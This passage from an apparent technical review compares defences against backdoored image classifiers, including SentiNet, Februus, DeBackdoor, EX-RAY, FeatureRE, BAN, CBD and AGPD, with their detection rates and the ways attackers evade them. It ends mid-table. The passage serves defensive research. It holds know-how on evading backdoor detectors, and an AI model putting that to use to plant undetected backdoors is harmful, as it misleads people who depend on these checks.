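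These results are encouraging for adversarial patches, but the experiments used a network without a backdoor. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can also control training, which gives them many more options, but Chou and colleagues don't test a network trained specifically to evade SentiNet.

The SentiNet paper suggests one way to make probing riskier for an attacker. SentiNet could also examine the network's second or third most likely answer, and might then detect a sticker that had failed to change the top one.

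### Run time

The workshop version puts SentiNet's run time at about 2.5 seconds per picture, assuming that the network needs 0.1 seconds to classify a picture or a batch of pictures. On the hardware that Chou and colleagues used, the network took 2.5 seconds to do this.

The longer version reports that selective search took 2.25 seconds and each saliency map 0.35 seconds. Running all the steps one after another took 23.3 seconds. Running independent steps in parallel reduced this to 7.6 seconds, about three times as long as the network took on its own.

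The threefold overhead applies only to a slow network, because selective search doesn't get faster when the network does. With a network that takes 0.1 seconds to classify an image, SentiNet would take about 2.5 seconds, or 25 times as long. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 35 metres in that time. Chou and colleagues think the delay may be acceptable for face recognition but impractical for self-driving cars, even though road signs are one of their test cases.

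SentiNet also needs a lot of extra computation. With three candidate regions, 100 test images and two tests per region, the network must classify 600 additional images for every picture SentiNet checks. Systems that normally process pictures in large batches would need about 100 times as much memory to check them in parallel.

### Patterns outside the scope

Chou and colleagues exclude patterns made of disjoint pieces and patterns that work on only one image. The test with two patches is consistent with this, because each patch was a complete copy of the attack. If several stickers work only in combination, SentiNet's mask has to include all of them, or the pasted region may have no effect.

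A pattern that works on only one image would evade SentiNet's main test, because pasting it onto other images would not change how they are classified. But the attacker would have to know the image in advance, which is difficult when a camera is filming a changing scene.

SentiNet's detection rate varies widely among backdoors that compute a new trigger for each picture. Qi and colleagues tested it on three such attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught every poisoned image in one, 9.7% in another and 2.3% in WaNet, the warping attack. The first result shows that a trigger can vary between pictures and still work when SentiNet pastes it onto a different one.

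In these experiments, Qi and colleagues used SentiNet to search training data instead of checking incoming images, and set it to flag 5% of the clean images. They gave it the exact location of any patch trigger. SentiNet caught 100% of the poisoned images in the attack from *BadNets* and in a trojan attack, on both CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. These results are good evidence that the pasting test works, but not that SentiNet would have found the patches itself.

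Qi and colleagues also tested a backdoor that works on only one base class. SentiNet caught all the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but an average of only 22% on the traffic signs, where results varied widely across three runs. There are 43 classes of sign, so few test images are likely to belong to the base class, and the pasted trigger can therefore change few of the model's predictions. This supports the idea that a similar problem affected the road-sign experiment by Chou and colleagues.

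### Comparison with Chan and Ong

The table compares what SentiNet and Chan and Ong's method need, and the trigger sizes for which each has results.

| | Chan and Ong | SentiNet |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | After training, before the network goes into use | Each time a picture arrives |
| Images it needs | The full training set, including any poisoned images | About 100 clean test images, and clean pictures for fitting the curve |
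| Access to the network | Input gradients, and the ability to retrain | Gradients in a late layer |
| Main assumption about the attack | All poisoned images come from one base class | A small region changes the answer on many different pictures |
| Small triggers | Worked on single pixels | Worked on stickers and patches, with no test on single pixels |
| Large triggers | Worked on whole-image overlays at 20% opacity | Worked on patches covering 25%, but missed partly transparent ones above about 35% |
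| Result | A repaired network | A warning about one picture |

Someone who downloads a finished model can use only SentiNet, which needs the model's weights and some clean pictures. Someone who trains a network on images from the internet has all the training data but may not be sure that any of it is clean. *TCAP* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, lists the need for clean reference data among SentiNet's drawbacks.

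#### Faint triggers that cover the whole image

The methods differ most on overlays. SentiNet can cut out only part of an overlay, and that part also contains some of the original picture, so pasting that part onto a test image transfers an incomplete trigger.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, SentiNet caught 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned with an overlay, fewer than flagging 5% of the images at random would have caught. The backdoor was working, with an attack success rate of 93.5%. On the traffic signs, SentiNet caught only 42.2%.

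Chan and Ong caught between 87.4% and 96.0% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned with overlays, and flagged at most 2.5% of the clean images in the target class. Both groups used a ResNet-18, but Qi and colleagues poisoned about 150 images and Chan and Ong poisoned 500, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the number of poisoned images should have little effect on SentiNet, since it examines one image at a time and needs only a working backdoor.

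#### Very small triggers

Chan and Ong provide the only direct evidence on single-pixel triggers, catching 84.4% to 100% of the poisoned images. SentiNet might also detect a trigger this small. Its mask would be much larger than one pixel, but pasting the whole region onto other images in the same place would still transfer the trigger. This depends on the saliency map highlighting the right area, and Chou and colleagues didn't test single-pixel triggers.

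Single-pixel triggers are mainly a concern when the attacker can edit image files, because a camera is unlikely to capture one reliably. The lack of evidence on whether SentiNet detects them therefore matters less for the physical attacks it is designed to catch.

#### Triggers that move, and attacks without a backdoor

SentiNet has an advantage over Chan and Ong's method when the trigger can appear anywhere. Chou and colleagues placed their patches at random locations, and SentiNet still detected 98.5% of the successful attacks. Chan and Ong tested only triggers in fixed locations, and varying the location would probably weaken the signal their method relies on.

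SentiNet can also detect an adversarial patch made after training, which checks of the training data cannot find because the patch was never in that data.

Chan and Ong also assume that an attack affects a single base class, while SentiNet works best when the trigger affects every class.

A defender who both trains and runs a network could use Chan and Ong's method to look for faint overlays and single pixels in the training data, then use SentiNet on incoming pictures to catch stickers. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. It would still require SentiNet's extra computation at run time, and there is no good evidence that either method detects solid triggers that cover half the picture.

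## How well saliency maps find triggers

SentiNet relies on Grad-CAM to highlight the trigger, but it is usually hard to check whether a saliency map is correct, because nobody knows which pixels in an ordinary photograph the network relied on. A person can judge whether a map looks sensible, but if a network has learned to recognise ships by the water around them, a correct map will highlight the water and look wrong.

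Testers can use a planted trigger to check a saliency map because they know exactly where the trigger is. If adding a grey square to a picture changes a network's prediction from "ship" to "frog", the square must be responsible, because nothing else in the picture changed. A good map for "frog" should therefore highlight the square.

### Seven methods on 36 models

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used this idea to test seven ways of making saliency maps. Four of them, including Grad-CAM, use gradients. The other three cover or alter parts of the picture and measure how the model's output changes. One of these, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the results to estimate how much each region contributed.

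One study used 36 ImageNet classifiers with planted backdoors, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the models had a single target class, and their trigger was a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. These squares cover 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The square was either always in the bottom-right corner or in random places. The other 18 models had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

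For each model, Lin and colleagues took 100 test pictures, added the trigger and made a saliency map with each method. They used an edge-finding algorithm to draw a box around the highlighted region, and then measured two main things:

- **Overlap** is the area that the box and the trigger share, divided by the total area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't touch.
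- **The recovering rate** is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly after the tester replaces everything inside the box with the original, clean pixels.

The two measures can rank boxes differently. Suppose a 20 × 20 pixel trigger lies inside a 50 × 50 pixel box. The overlap is only 400/2,500 = 0.16, but restoring the box removes the whole trigger. A 10 × 16 pixel box inside the same trigger has a higher overlap, 160/400 = 0.40, but restoring it leaves 60% of the trigger in the picture.

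The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on the single-target models.

| Trigger | VGG-16, overlap | VGG-16, recovering rate | ResNet-50, overlap | ResNet-50, recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, corner | 0.26 | 63% | 0.16 | 100% |
| 40 pixels, corner | 0.17 | 13% | 0.59 | 100% |
| 60 pixels, corner | 0.22 | 24% | 0.74 | 92% |
| 20 pixels, random | 0.23 | 51% | 0.17 | 97% |
| 40 pixels, random | 0.42 | 58% | 0.63 | 91% |
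| 60 pixels, random | 0.23 | 22% | 0.40 | 47% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM usually highlighted a region that contained the whole trigger, so restoring that region nearly always worked. The exception was the largest square trigger when it was placed at random locations. On VGG-16, Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger was often enough to keep the backdoor active. The overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger was almost the same on both networks (0.16 and 0.17), but the recovering rate was 100% on ResNet-50 and 13% on VGG-16.

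The weak results on VGG-16 matter for SentiNet because Chou and colleagues used that architecture for both their face recogniser and their ImageNet classifier. But each row of the table comes from only one model per architecture, and the VGG-16 figures show no clear pattern with trigger size or position. Retraining the same model might change them considerably.

LIME had the highest recovering rate on 22 of the 36 models, but it did worse with larger triggers. On the single-target models, its rate was 86% to 98% for the smallest squares and 60% to 81% for the largest. Its average overlap on these models was between 0.31 and 0.57, so it can't have revealed the entire trigger consistently, although Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can reveal all of it. The methods that alter the picture are slower than Grad-CAM because they run the model many times. The slowest took more than 75 seconds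 per map on VGG-16, too long for most run-time checks.

### What a poor match would cost SentiNet

Lin and colleagues warn that imperfect maps make it hard to clean a picture by removing the highlighted region, and they cite SentiNet as an affected method. But SentiNet's main test pastes the region onto other pictures, so the map has to meet a different requirement.

The recovering rate doesn't show whether SentiNet would succeed. Suppose a network responds to any quarter of a striped square, and the saliency map highlights just one quarter. Restoring that quarter leaves the other three in place, so the backdoor still works and the recovering rate is zero. Yet pasting the same quarter onto clean pictures would fool the network every time. If the network instead needs the whole square, restoring one quarter disables the backdoor, but pasting that quarter onto clean pictures has no effect.

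A region that is too large contains the whole trigger but can make the attack look like a harmless close-up. For the smallest squares on ResNet-50, an overlap of 0.16 corresponds to a region of about 5% of the picture, which should do little harm. For the largest squares in random places, the overlap of 0.40 would correspond to about 18% of the picture if the region contained the whole trigger.

Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around edges in the map, whereas SentiNet applies a cut-off to the map and subtracts the masks for other classes, so their study is also not a direct test of SentiNet. SentiNet caught more than 98% of the attacks on both of its VGG-16 networks, so its masks must usually have contained enough of the trigger to work.

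### Doubts about the scoring

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found that the results depend heavily on how the tester turns a map into a region. They object that Lin and colleagues' fixed threshold selects very different areas in different pictures, and that a rectangle is a poor fit for a trigger with a complicated shape. They also object that Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient for some methods but not for others.

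The new scoring method selects as many of the brightest pixels in the saliency map as the trigger contains and compares them directly with the trigger. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, LIME's overlap was at most 0.18 with the original scoring and at least 0.88 with the new one. Grad-CAM did badly with both, at most 0.10 under the original scoring and 0.01 under the new one.

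Grad-CAM's coarse maps may explain part of this. The brightest few pixels will tend to be near the middle of one of the map's large blocks, so they can miss a small trigger at the block's edge even when Grad-CAM has found the right block. A method that removes or pastes a larger region could still capture the trigger, so a score near zero here probably understates how useful Grad-CAM is to a defender.

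Ya and colleagues also question whether the trigger is a reliable ground truth. The added pixels caused the new answer, but the network may have learned only some of them. A map that highlights only those pixels would be correct and still get a low score. They searched backdoored networks for other patterns that activate the backdoor and found many that worked better than the original trigger and were far away from it.

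They therefore trained networks to respond only to the original trigger. On CIFAR-10, the share of reconstructed patterns that overlapped substantially with the trigger rose from 42% to 100%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.7% to 78.3%. On these networks, LIME still ranked first, while Grad-CAM was last on CIFAR-10 and tied for last on GTSRB. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) similarly warns that how a map is processed and which prediction is explained can make such comparisons unreliable.

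### A trigger in a chest X-ray

Grad-CAM's highlighted region did move to the trigger in a medical imaging example. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a network that detects 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They added the trigger, a block of black pixels between 1 × 1 and 4 × 4 in size, to 40% of the training images.

For a clean X-ray, the map highlighted the patient's lungs. When the researchers added the trigger at the centre of the same image, the highlighted area moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. Applying Grad-CAM to a layer in the middle of the network located the trigger more precisely. The researchers suggest this is because a few black pixels are a simple feature, which earlier layers may detect better.

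Nwadike and colleagues propose that saliency maps could help radiologists question suspicious predictions. Their evidence is a single X-ray at three stages of training, and they didn't measure how much the maps overlapped with the trigger. They also didn't test a trigger placed where a radiologist would already expect the map to be bright, such as over a diseased part of the lung. An attacker who controls training can also train a model to give misleading explanations.

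### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

Februus puts the highlighted region to a practical test by removing it from every incoming picture. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, designed it for systems such as self-driving cars, which still need an answer when a picture contains a trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Grad-CAM makes a map for the model's answer.
2. Februus replaces the most influential region with a plain box. A threshold determines the size of this region.
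3. A generative network fills the box with plausible content, based on the rest of the picture.
4. The original model classifies the repainted picture.

The defender sets the threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while keeping the drop in accuracy on clean test pictures below 2 percentage points. They train the repainting network to fill in areas cut at random from clean, unlabelled pictures. During training, two other networks evaluate the result, one using the whole picture and the other only the repainted area.

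The table shows the results in per cent. The attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets before Februus.

| Dataset | Attack success rate after Februus | Accuracy on triggered pictures after Februus | Accuracy on clean pictures, before | Accuracy on clean pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| German traffic signs | 0.00 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
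| Faces | 0.00 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Februus doesn't flag pictures as triggered, so it has no false-alarm rate, but it does alter clean pictures. On both sets of traffic signs, accuracy after Februus had altered the pictures was lower for clean ones than for triggered ones. This is probably because it removes a sticker from a triggered sign but removes an informative part of a clean sign.

Large triggers are difficult mainly because they leave the repainting network less of the picture to work from. On the German signs, accuracy began to fall once a Post-it note covered more than 14% of the picture. At 25%, the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but the classifier got 80.6% of the pictures right. Grad-CAM still found enough of the note to disable the backdoor, but the repainting network couldn't reconstruct everything behind it.

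Februus was less successful when the trigger worked only on certain base classes. In a face recogniser with 170 classes, where the trigger worked on 50, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 98.0% to 15.2%.

Doan and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM is insensitive to the size and location of triggers, which conflicts with the findings of Lin and colleagues. Their face recogniser is a VGG-16, the same architecture on which restoring Grad-CAM's region repaired at most 63% of pictures in the single-target tests. The two studies used different triggers and training data, but the choice of region may matter more. Ya and colleagues identify the threshold as the scoring choice with the largest effect. Doan and colleagues tuned theirs to remove as much as the task allowed, and removing too much does little harm if the repainting is good. *Februus* therefore shows that Grad-CAM's region can be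 good enough for removal, but not that it closely matches the trigger.

### Vision transformers

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the image into square patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much information each patch passes to the others. These weights provide another way to make a saliency map.

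Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of network using a 30 × 30 pixel trigger hidden in the training images. They placed a black square of the same size over the brightest point of the saliency map, measured its overlap with the trigger, and checked whether the attack still worked. They averaged the results over ten pairs of classes.

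| Network | Type | Overlap | Attack success rate, before | Attack success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% |

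The black square greatly weakened the attack on all three transformers but had almost no effect on the convolutional networks. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, because three saliency-map methods failed on ResNet-18. But they used a separate method for the transformers, based on attention weights and gradients, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the method.

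The attack may also explain why the overlap on ResNet-50 was much lower than in the study by Lin and colleagues. The poisoned training images never showed the trigger, and Subramanya and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, so the earlier layers could not learn to detect the trigger.

Newer work suggests that attention is a good guide to patch triggers but not to faint whole-image ones. Each layer of a transformer computes several sets of attention weights, called heads, which normally focus on different parts of an image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DetectViT* that a patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same place. With a faint whole-image trigger, some heads spread their attention widely while others focus on a few image patches.

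Their detector measures both effects. A score for agreement between heads caught 90% to 100% of triggered pictures in three patch attacks, but none in an attack that used a faint overlay. A second score, for how much the heads differ in focus, caught 96% of the pictures with the overlay. Using both scores, the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% to 5.9% of clean pictures, depending on the model. When the thresholds were set using different pictures, the false-alarm rate reached 20% on one model.

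Huang and colleagues tested whether attention reveals that a trigger is present, but not how closely the highlighted area matches it. Their results still suggest that a method like SentiNet could find patch triggers in a transformer but would have no single region to cut out for an overlay. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) also found that transformers process fixed patches differently from triggers spread across the picture.

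## Detectors that assume no particular trigger size or place

Neural Cleanse flags a model based on the size of the patterns it recovers, and SentiNet works only if the trigger is small enough to cut out. Later detectors use other measures, such as how often a recovered pattern works, which of the network's features it changes, or how the model responds to noise. Most of them still limit the trigger's size, because a search without limits can find a working pattern in almost any model.

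### Searching for any pattern that works

The simplest alternative to judging a possible trigger by its size is to use its attack success rate, the share of pictures it sends to the target class. If a model has a backdoor that works on any picture, some pattern must send nearly every picture to that class. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for that pattern using only a few clean pictures and the model's output probabilities.

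The defender first chooses a family of triggers, such as solid patches, overlays or warping. For patches, the search then uses simulated annealing to adjust the position, size, shape and colours together. It starts with a random patch and makes small random changes, keeping those that make the patch work better. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make the patch worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one.

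The ordinary success rate is a poor guide for small steps, because it changes only when a picture moves into the target class. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version. For each picture, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the score is the average over all pictures of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

The number λ controls how closely the score follows the ordinary success rate. Suppose λ is 10 and a change to the patch raises δ from −0.5 to −0.1. The model still doesn't predict the target class, but the picture's score rises from 0.007 to 0.27, so the search counts the change as an improvement.

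DeBackdoor searches each class separately and doesn't compare the classes afterwards, so it can detect attacks that target many classes. Neural Cleanse misses these attacks because it flags classes with unusually small masks, and the attacks make small masks common.

On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.0 for overlays on all four datasets and for patches on three. On the fourth, the MNIST digits, its AUC for patches was 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10 × 10 pixels, or 13% of the picture, which is enough to redraw a digit. The search also found patterns that worked as triggers in clean models, mostly in the middle of the picture, and every wrongly predicted target class was the digit eight. A high success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the defender also limits the size of the patch.

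A perfect AUC also doesn't guarantee that a defender will choose the right threshold. Popovic and colleagues tested LIRA, an attack that learns to add faint noise to each picture. When the attack had one target class, backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored 75% on average, compared with 16% for clean models. The two groups' scores didn't overlap, but the paper's standard threshold of 95% would have missed many of the backdoored models, and a defender with a single suspect model wouldn't know to lower it.

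The defender also has to choose the right family of triggers. To detect the warping attack WaNet, the search used the same type of warping grid as the attack, with grid sizes from the paper that introduced WaNet. Even a suitable family may not be enough, as the *Checkerboard* attack showed.

### Comparing a trigger with the natural differences between classes

If a search finds a working pattern in a clean model, the pattern usually exploits a real difference between two classes. A pattern that turns cats into birds might add something like a beak, or hide the cat's ears. A planted trigger can be unrelated to either animal. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, use this distinction in a detector called EX-RAY. It works in four steps:

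1. An existing inversion method finds a pattern that makes the model classify cats as birds.
2. EX-RAY compares clean cats with clean birds at an inner layer of the network. It finds the smallest set of features that, when swapped between a cat and a bird, also swaps the model's answers.
3. It does the same for clean cats and cats with the pattern.
4. If the two sets of features have little in common, EX-RAY reports a backdoor.

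Each set is a mask with one entry per feature, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully swapped). EX-RAY measures the overlap between two masks by adding up the smaller of the two entries for each feature, then dividing by the total of the mask with the smaller total. If the cat–bird mask is (1, 0.5, 0, 0), a pattern with the mask (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) has an overlap of 1.3/1.3 = 1, so it looks natural. A pattern with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 0) has an overlap of 0.2/1.2 = 0.17, which suggests a planted trigger. EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other.

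EX-RAY has to swap features in both directions because a pattern in a clean model may work by hiding the cat's features without adding any of the bird's. If EX-RAY only copied features from birds to cats, it would find little in common with this pattern and raise a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS, an older scanner that relies on trigger size. They first tested composite attacks, in which the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a butterfly that makes the model classify a cat as a bird. Across five datasets, ABS alone caught 71 of 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 45 of 100 clean ones. With EX-RAY, it caught 92 and wrongly flagged 21. They then tested triggers that look like reflections in a window and can cover the whole picture. Adding EX-RAY raised accuracy from 0.55–0.68 to 0.80–0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, since half of the models were clean.

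Trigger size still matters in the first step. Liu and colleagues limited the pattern to half the picture for composite attacks and a quarter for reflections. EX-RAY also sometimes fails to flag a model that has a backdoor. On the TrojAI training models, it removed 78% to 100% of false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

An attacker can exploit EX-RAY's comparison by making the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues used pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog". EX-RAY detected all the models with the two smaller pieces but only half of those with the largest. But the largest piece also fooled clean models 70% of the time, so planting a backdoor gave the attacker little extra advantage.

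### Searching for triggers in the network's features

EX-RAY can only evaluate a pattern that another method has found, and a search over pixels may not find one for a warp or a colour filter. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, move the search into the network's features. Their method, FeatureRE, divides the network at its last convolutional layer and applies the insertion formula there:

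a′ = (1 − m)a + mt

Here a is the list of feature values for a clean picture, t is the pattern of values that the trigger produces, and m is the mask that selects which features to replace. The second half of the network should then output the target class.

This works because a trigger has to override everything else in a picture, so some features should have nearly the same values in every triggered picture, whatever else it shows. Wang and colleagues plotted these values for six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and found that those of most triggered pictures lay close to a plane, while those of clean pictures did not.

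The search could easily find feature values that no real picture would produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network to alter clean pictures so that they produce the required values. The altered pictures must stay close to the originals, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. These limits replace the limit on the trigger's area, and a warp can satisfy them even if it moves every pixel.

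On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE classified 98% of models correctly in the test with patches, 93% with colour filters, 93% with WaNet and 95% with triggers that change from picture to picture. K-Arm, which searches for small patches, scored 100%, 50%, 73% and 55% in the same four tests, in that order. An attacker who controls training can reduce FeatureRE's accuracy to 65% by making the trigger's features depend on the rest of the picture. Doing so also reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94% to 87%, which a buyer might notice.

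#### Learning the space as well as the trigger

In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) extend the insertion formula with a transformation φ:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mp)

The transformation φ converts the picture into another representation, the mask and pattern alter it there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into a picture. For a patch, φ can leave the picture as it is. For a colour filter or a warp, the search has to find a representation in which the trigger is a simple replacement. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse during the search.

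On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95% to nearly 100% of pictures for each of the eight attacks tested. The triggers Neural Cleanse recovered worked on about 90% for patches and other pixel patterns, but only 56% to 74% for filters, warping and reduced colour depth. UNICORN still limits the mask to 10% of the transformed representation and requires the altered picture to look similar to the original.

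These success rates don't measure how well UNICORN separates backdoored models from clean ones. False alarms are a particular concern because a search that allows more kinds of change is more likely to find one that fools a clean model.

### When feature-space detectors miss simple triggers

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared these detectors on CIFAR-10 models with three architectures. Each number in the table is a total out of 60 models. BTI-DBF is another feature-space detector, shown with a correction by Xu and colleagues.

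| Detector | Clean models wrongly flagged | Patches caught | Overlays caught | WaNet caught | Picture-specific triggers caught | Reduced colour depth caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

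The feature-space detectors were much better than Neural Cleanse at finding the more complex triggers, but worse at finding patches and overlays. A defender who replaced Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE would therefore miss more of the simplest attacks. UNICORN also wrongly flagged a third of the clean models.

Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, so its success with overlays is surprising. These models had probably learned to respond to a small part of the overlay, as has happened with other large triggers.

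Xu and colleagues explain that patches and overlays leave weaker traces in the network's late features than the complex attacks do. This can cause a detector to fail, as it did with BTI-DBF, which uses a mask to separate the features that support correct answers from those that serve the backdoor. The original version did not penalize the mask's size, so the mask could keep nearly every feature and leave almost none to examine. It caught 5 of 20 models with patches and none of 20 with overlays. Adding a size penalty raised these numbers to 18 and 20. Size therefore still matters in feature space, where it means the number of features in the mask.

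BAN detects backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It changes the network's weights slightly, in the way that most increases the loss on clean pictures. In a clean model, the resulting errors are spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, activating the backdoor is often the easiest way to cause errors, so the model assigns many pictures to the target class. BAN strengthens this effect by masking the features that support correct answers, then checks whether the errors concentrate on one class.

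A search took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean pictures. The search identifies the target class but doesn't produce a picture of the trigger, so it can't show anyone which sticker to look for.

### A guarantee that depends on the trigger's strength

None of these detectors is guaranteed to catch a particular attack. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) gives a condition under which its detector must raise an alarm, which depends on how much the trigger changes a picture and how well the trigger withstands noise.

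CBD takes one picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages each class's share over all the pictures and takes the largest average. Suppose there are four classes and the noise is too weak to change a clean model's answers, so each class averages 0.25. If a backdoor makes the model assign noisy copies of the other three pictures to the target class 20% of the time, that class's average rises to (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4.

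A robust trigger creates a large region around each triggered picture in which the model gives the target answer. If the trigger changes the picture only slightly, the clean picture lies close to that region, and noise can push it into the region.

To set the threshold, the defender trains a number of clean models on a small set of clean pictures and measures the same average for each. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the threshold, CBD is certain to detect the attack when

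Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Δ is the largest length, over the chosen pictures, of the vector of changes that the trigger makes. π is the lowest share of noisy triggered pictures that are still classified as the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

With σ = 1 and s = 0.6, a trigger that still works under noise 98% of the time is certain to be detected if Δ is below 1.8. If it works only 90% of the time, the limit falls to 1.0.

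Δ depends on both the trigger's area and its opacity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from dull green to pure red gives a Δ of 0.83. An overlay that changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 gives 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8. The overlay is outside both limits, even though people might not see it. The single pixel is inside them only if the model still responds to it under heavy noise, which seems unlikely.

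Xiang and colleagues mainly tested the guarantee on random patterns with a Δ of at most 0.75. A Δ of 0.75 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture would change each pixel value by about 3.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, CBD detected 98% of these attacks, and the guarantee also covered 98%. At its most sensitive setting, CBD detected 75% of the CIFAR-10 attacks that used the ordinary square patch from *BadNets*, but the guarantee covered only 25% of them. This setting also wrongly flagged 25% of clean models.

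Xiang and colleagues say that CBD can't detect WaNet because WaNet's warping is too fragile, but the same fragility makes the attack easy to stop. When they added noise to each incoming picture many times and used the model's most common answer, the attack success rate fell quickly with little loss of clean accuracy. CBD could therefore cover robust triggers while a noise-based defence covers fragile ones, though a strong overlay could still evade both.

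The same experiments tested Neural Cleanse, which caught between 20% and 95% of the models with overlays, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 20% to 40% of clean models. On CIFAR-10 it caught 60% of the models with overlays, whereas Xu and colleagues reported that it caught 59 of 60 with no false alarms. A detector's score can thus depend as much on how the testers trained the models as on the kind of trigger. Because the field relies on CIFAR-10, it is harder to know which result would hold on other datasets.

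### Gradients at an inner layer

A defender who has the training data can use AGPD, the detector from *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. It follows the same broad steps as Chan and Ong's method, but takes the gradient of the label's score with respect to an inner layer's features rather than the pixels.

For each image, AGPD averages this gradient over all positions in the layer, which leaves one number per feature. It then measures the angle between this vector and the vector of a clean reference image from the same class. The image with the largest angle becomes a second reference. If θ is an image's angle to the clean reference and θ′ its angle to the second one, the spread of the class is

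ρ = √(average of (cos θ − cos θ′)²)

In a clean class, the vectors point in similar directions, so both cosines are close to 1 and ρ is close to 0. If instead all the poisoned vectors are at right angles to all the clean ones, every clean image contributes (1 − 0)² = 1 and every poisoned image contributes (0 − 1)² = 1, so ρ is 1.

In this ideal case, the result doesn't depend on how many images the attacker poisoned. Chan and Ong's signal, by contrast, adds ε‖μ‖² to the largest eigenvalue, so it weakens as the poison ratio ε falls. This difference may help explain why AGPD still caught around 90% of poisoned images in most attacks when only 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. However, a single badly mislabelled picture could give a clean class a high ρ, a risk AGPD can reduce by averaging over many distant images instead of using just one.

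AGPD averages over positions, which should also help it detect triggers whose location varies. The same sticker in two corners activates similar features in different places, and averaging removes the information about where they were. In Chan and Ong's method, stickers in different corners produce separate signals. However, AGPD needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean, whereas Chan and Ong's method needs none.

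Unlike Chan and Ong's method, AGPD doesn't assume a single base class. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught an average of 96.7% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. It found large, faint triggers more easily than small, solid ones, catching nearly all the images with overlays at 20% opacity and 97.8% of those with WaNet, compared with 90.1% of those with patches.

Activation clustering averaged only 6.6% in the same tests, partly because of the poison ratio. The attacker usually poisoned 5,000 images, or 10% of the whole training set, so about half of the target class was poisoned. Activation clustering normally treats the smaller group as suspicious, which is unreliable when the two groups are about equal. Chan and Ong's filter would have the same problem.

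The paper also measured the effect of opacity directly by testing overlays at three opacities on images that already belonged to the target class. The table shows the results, in per cent, when AGPD averaged over 200 distant images.

| Opacity of the overlay | Attack success rate | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
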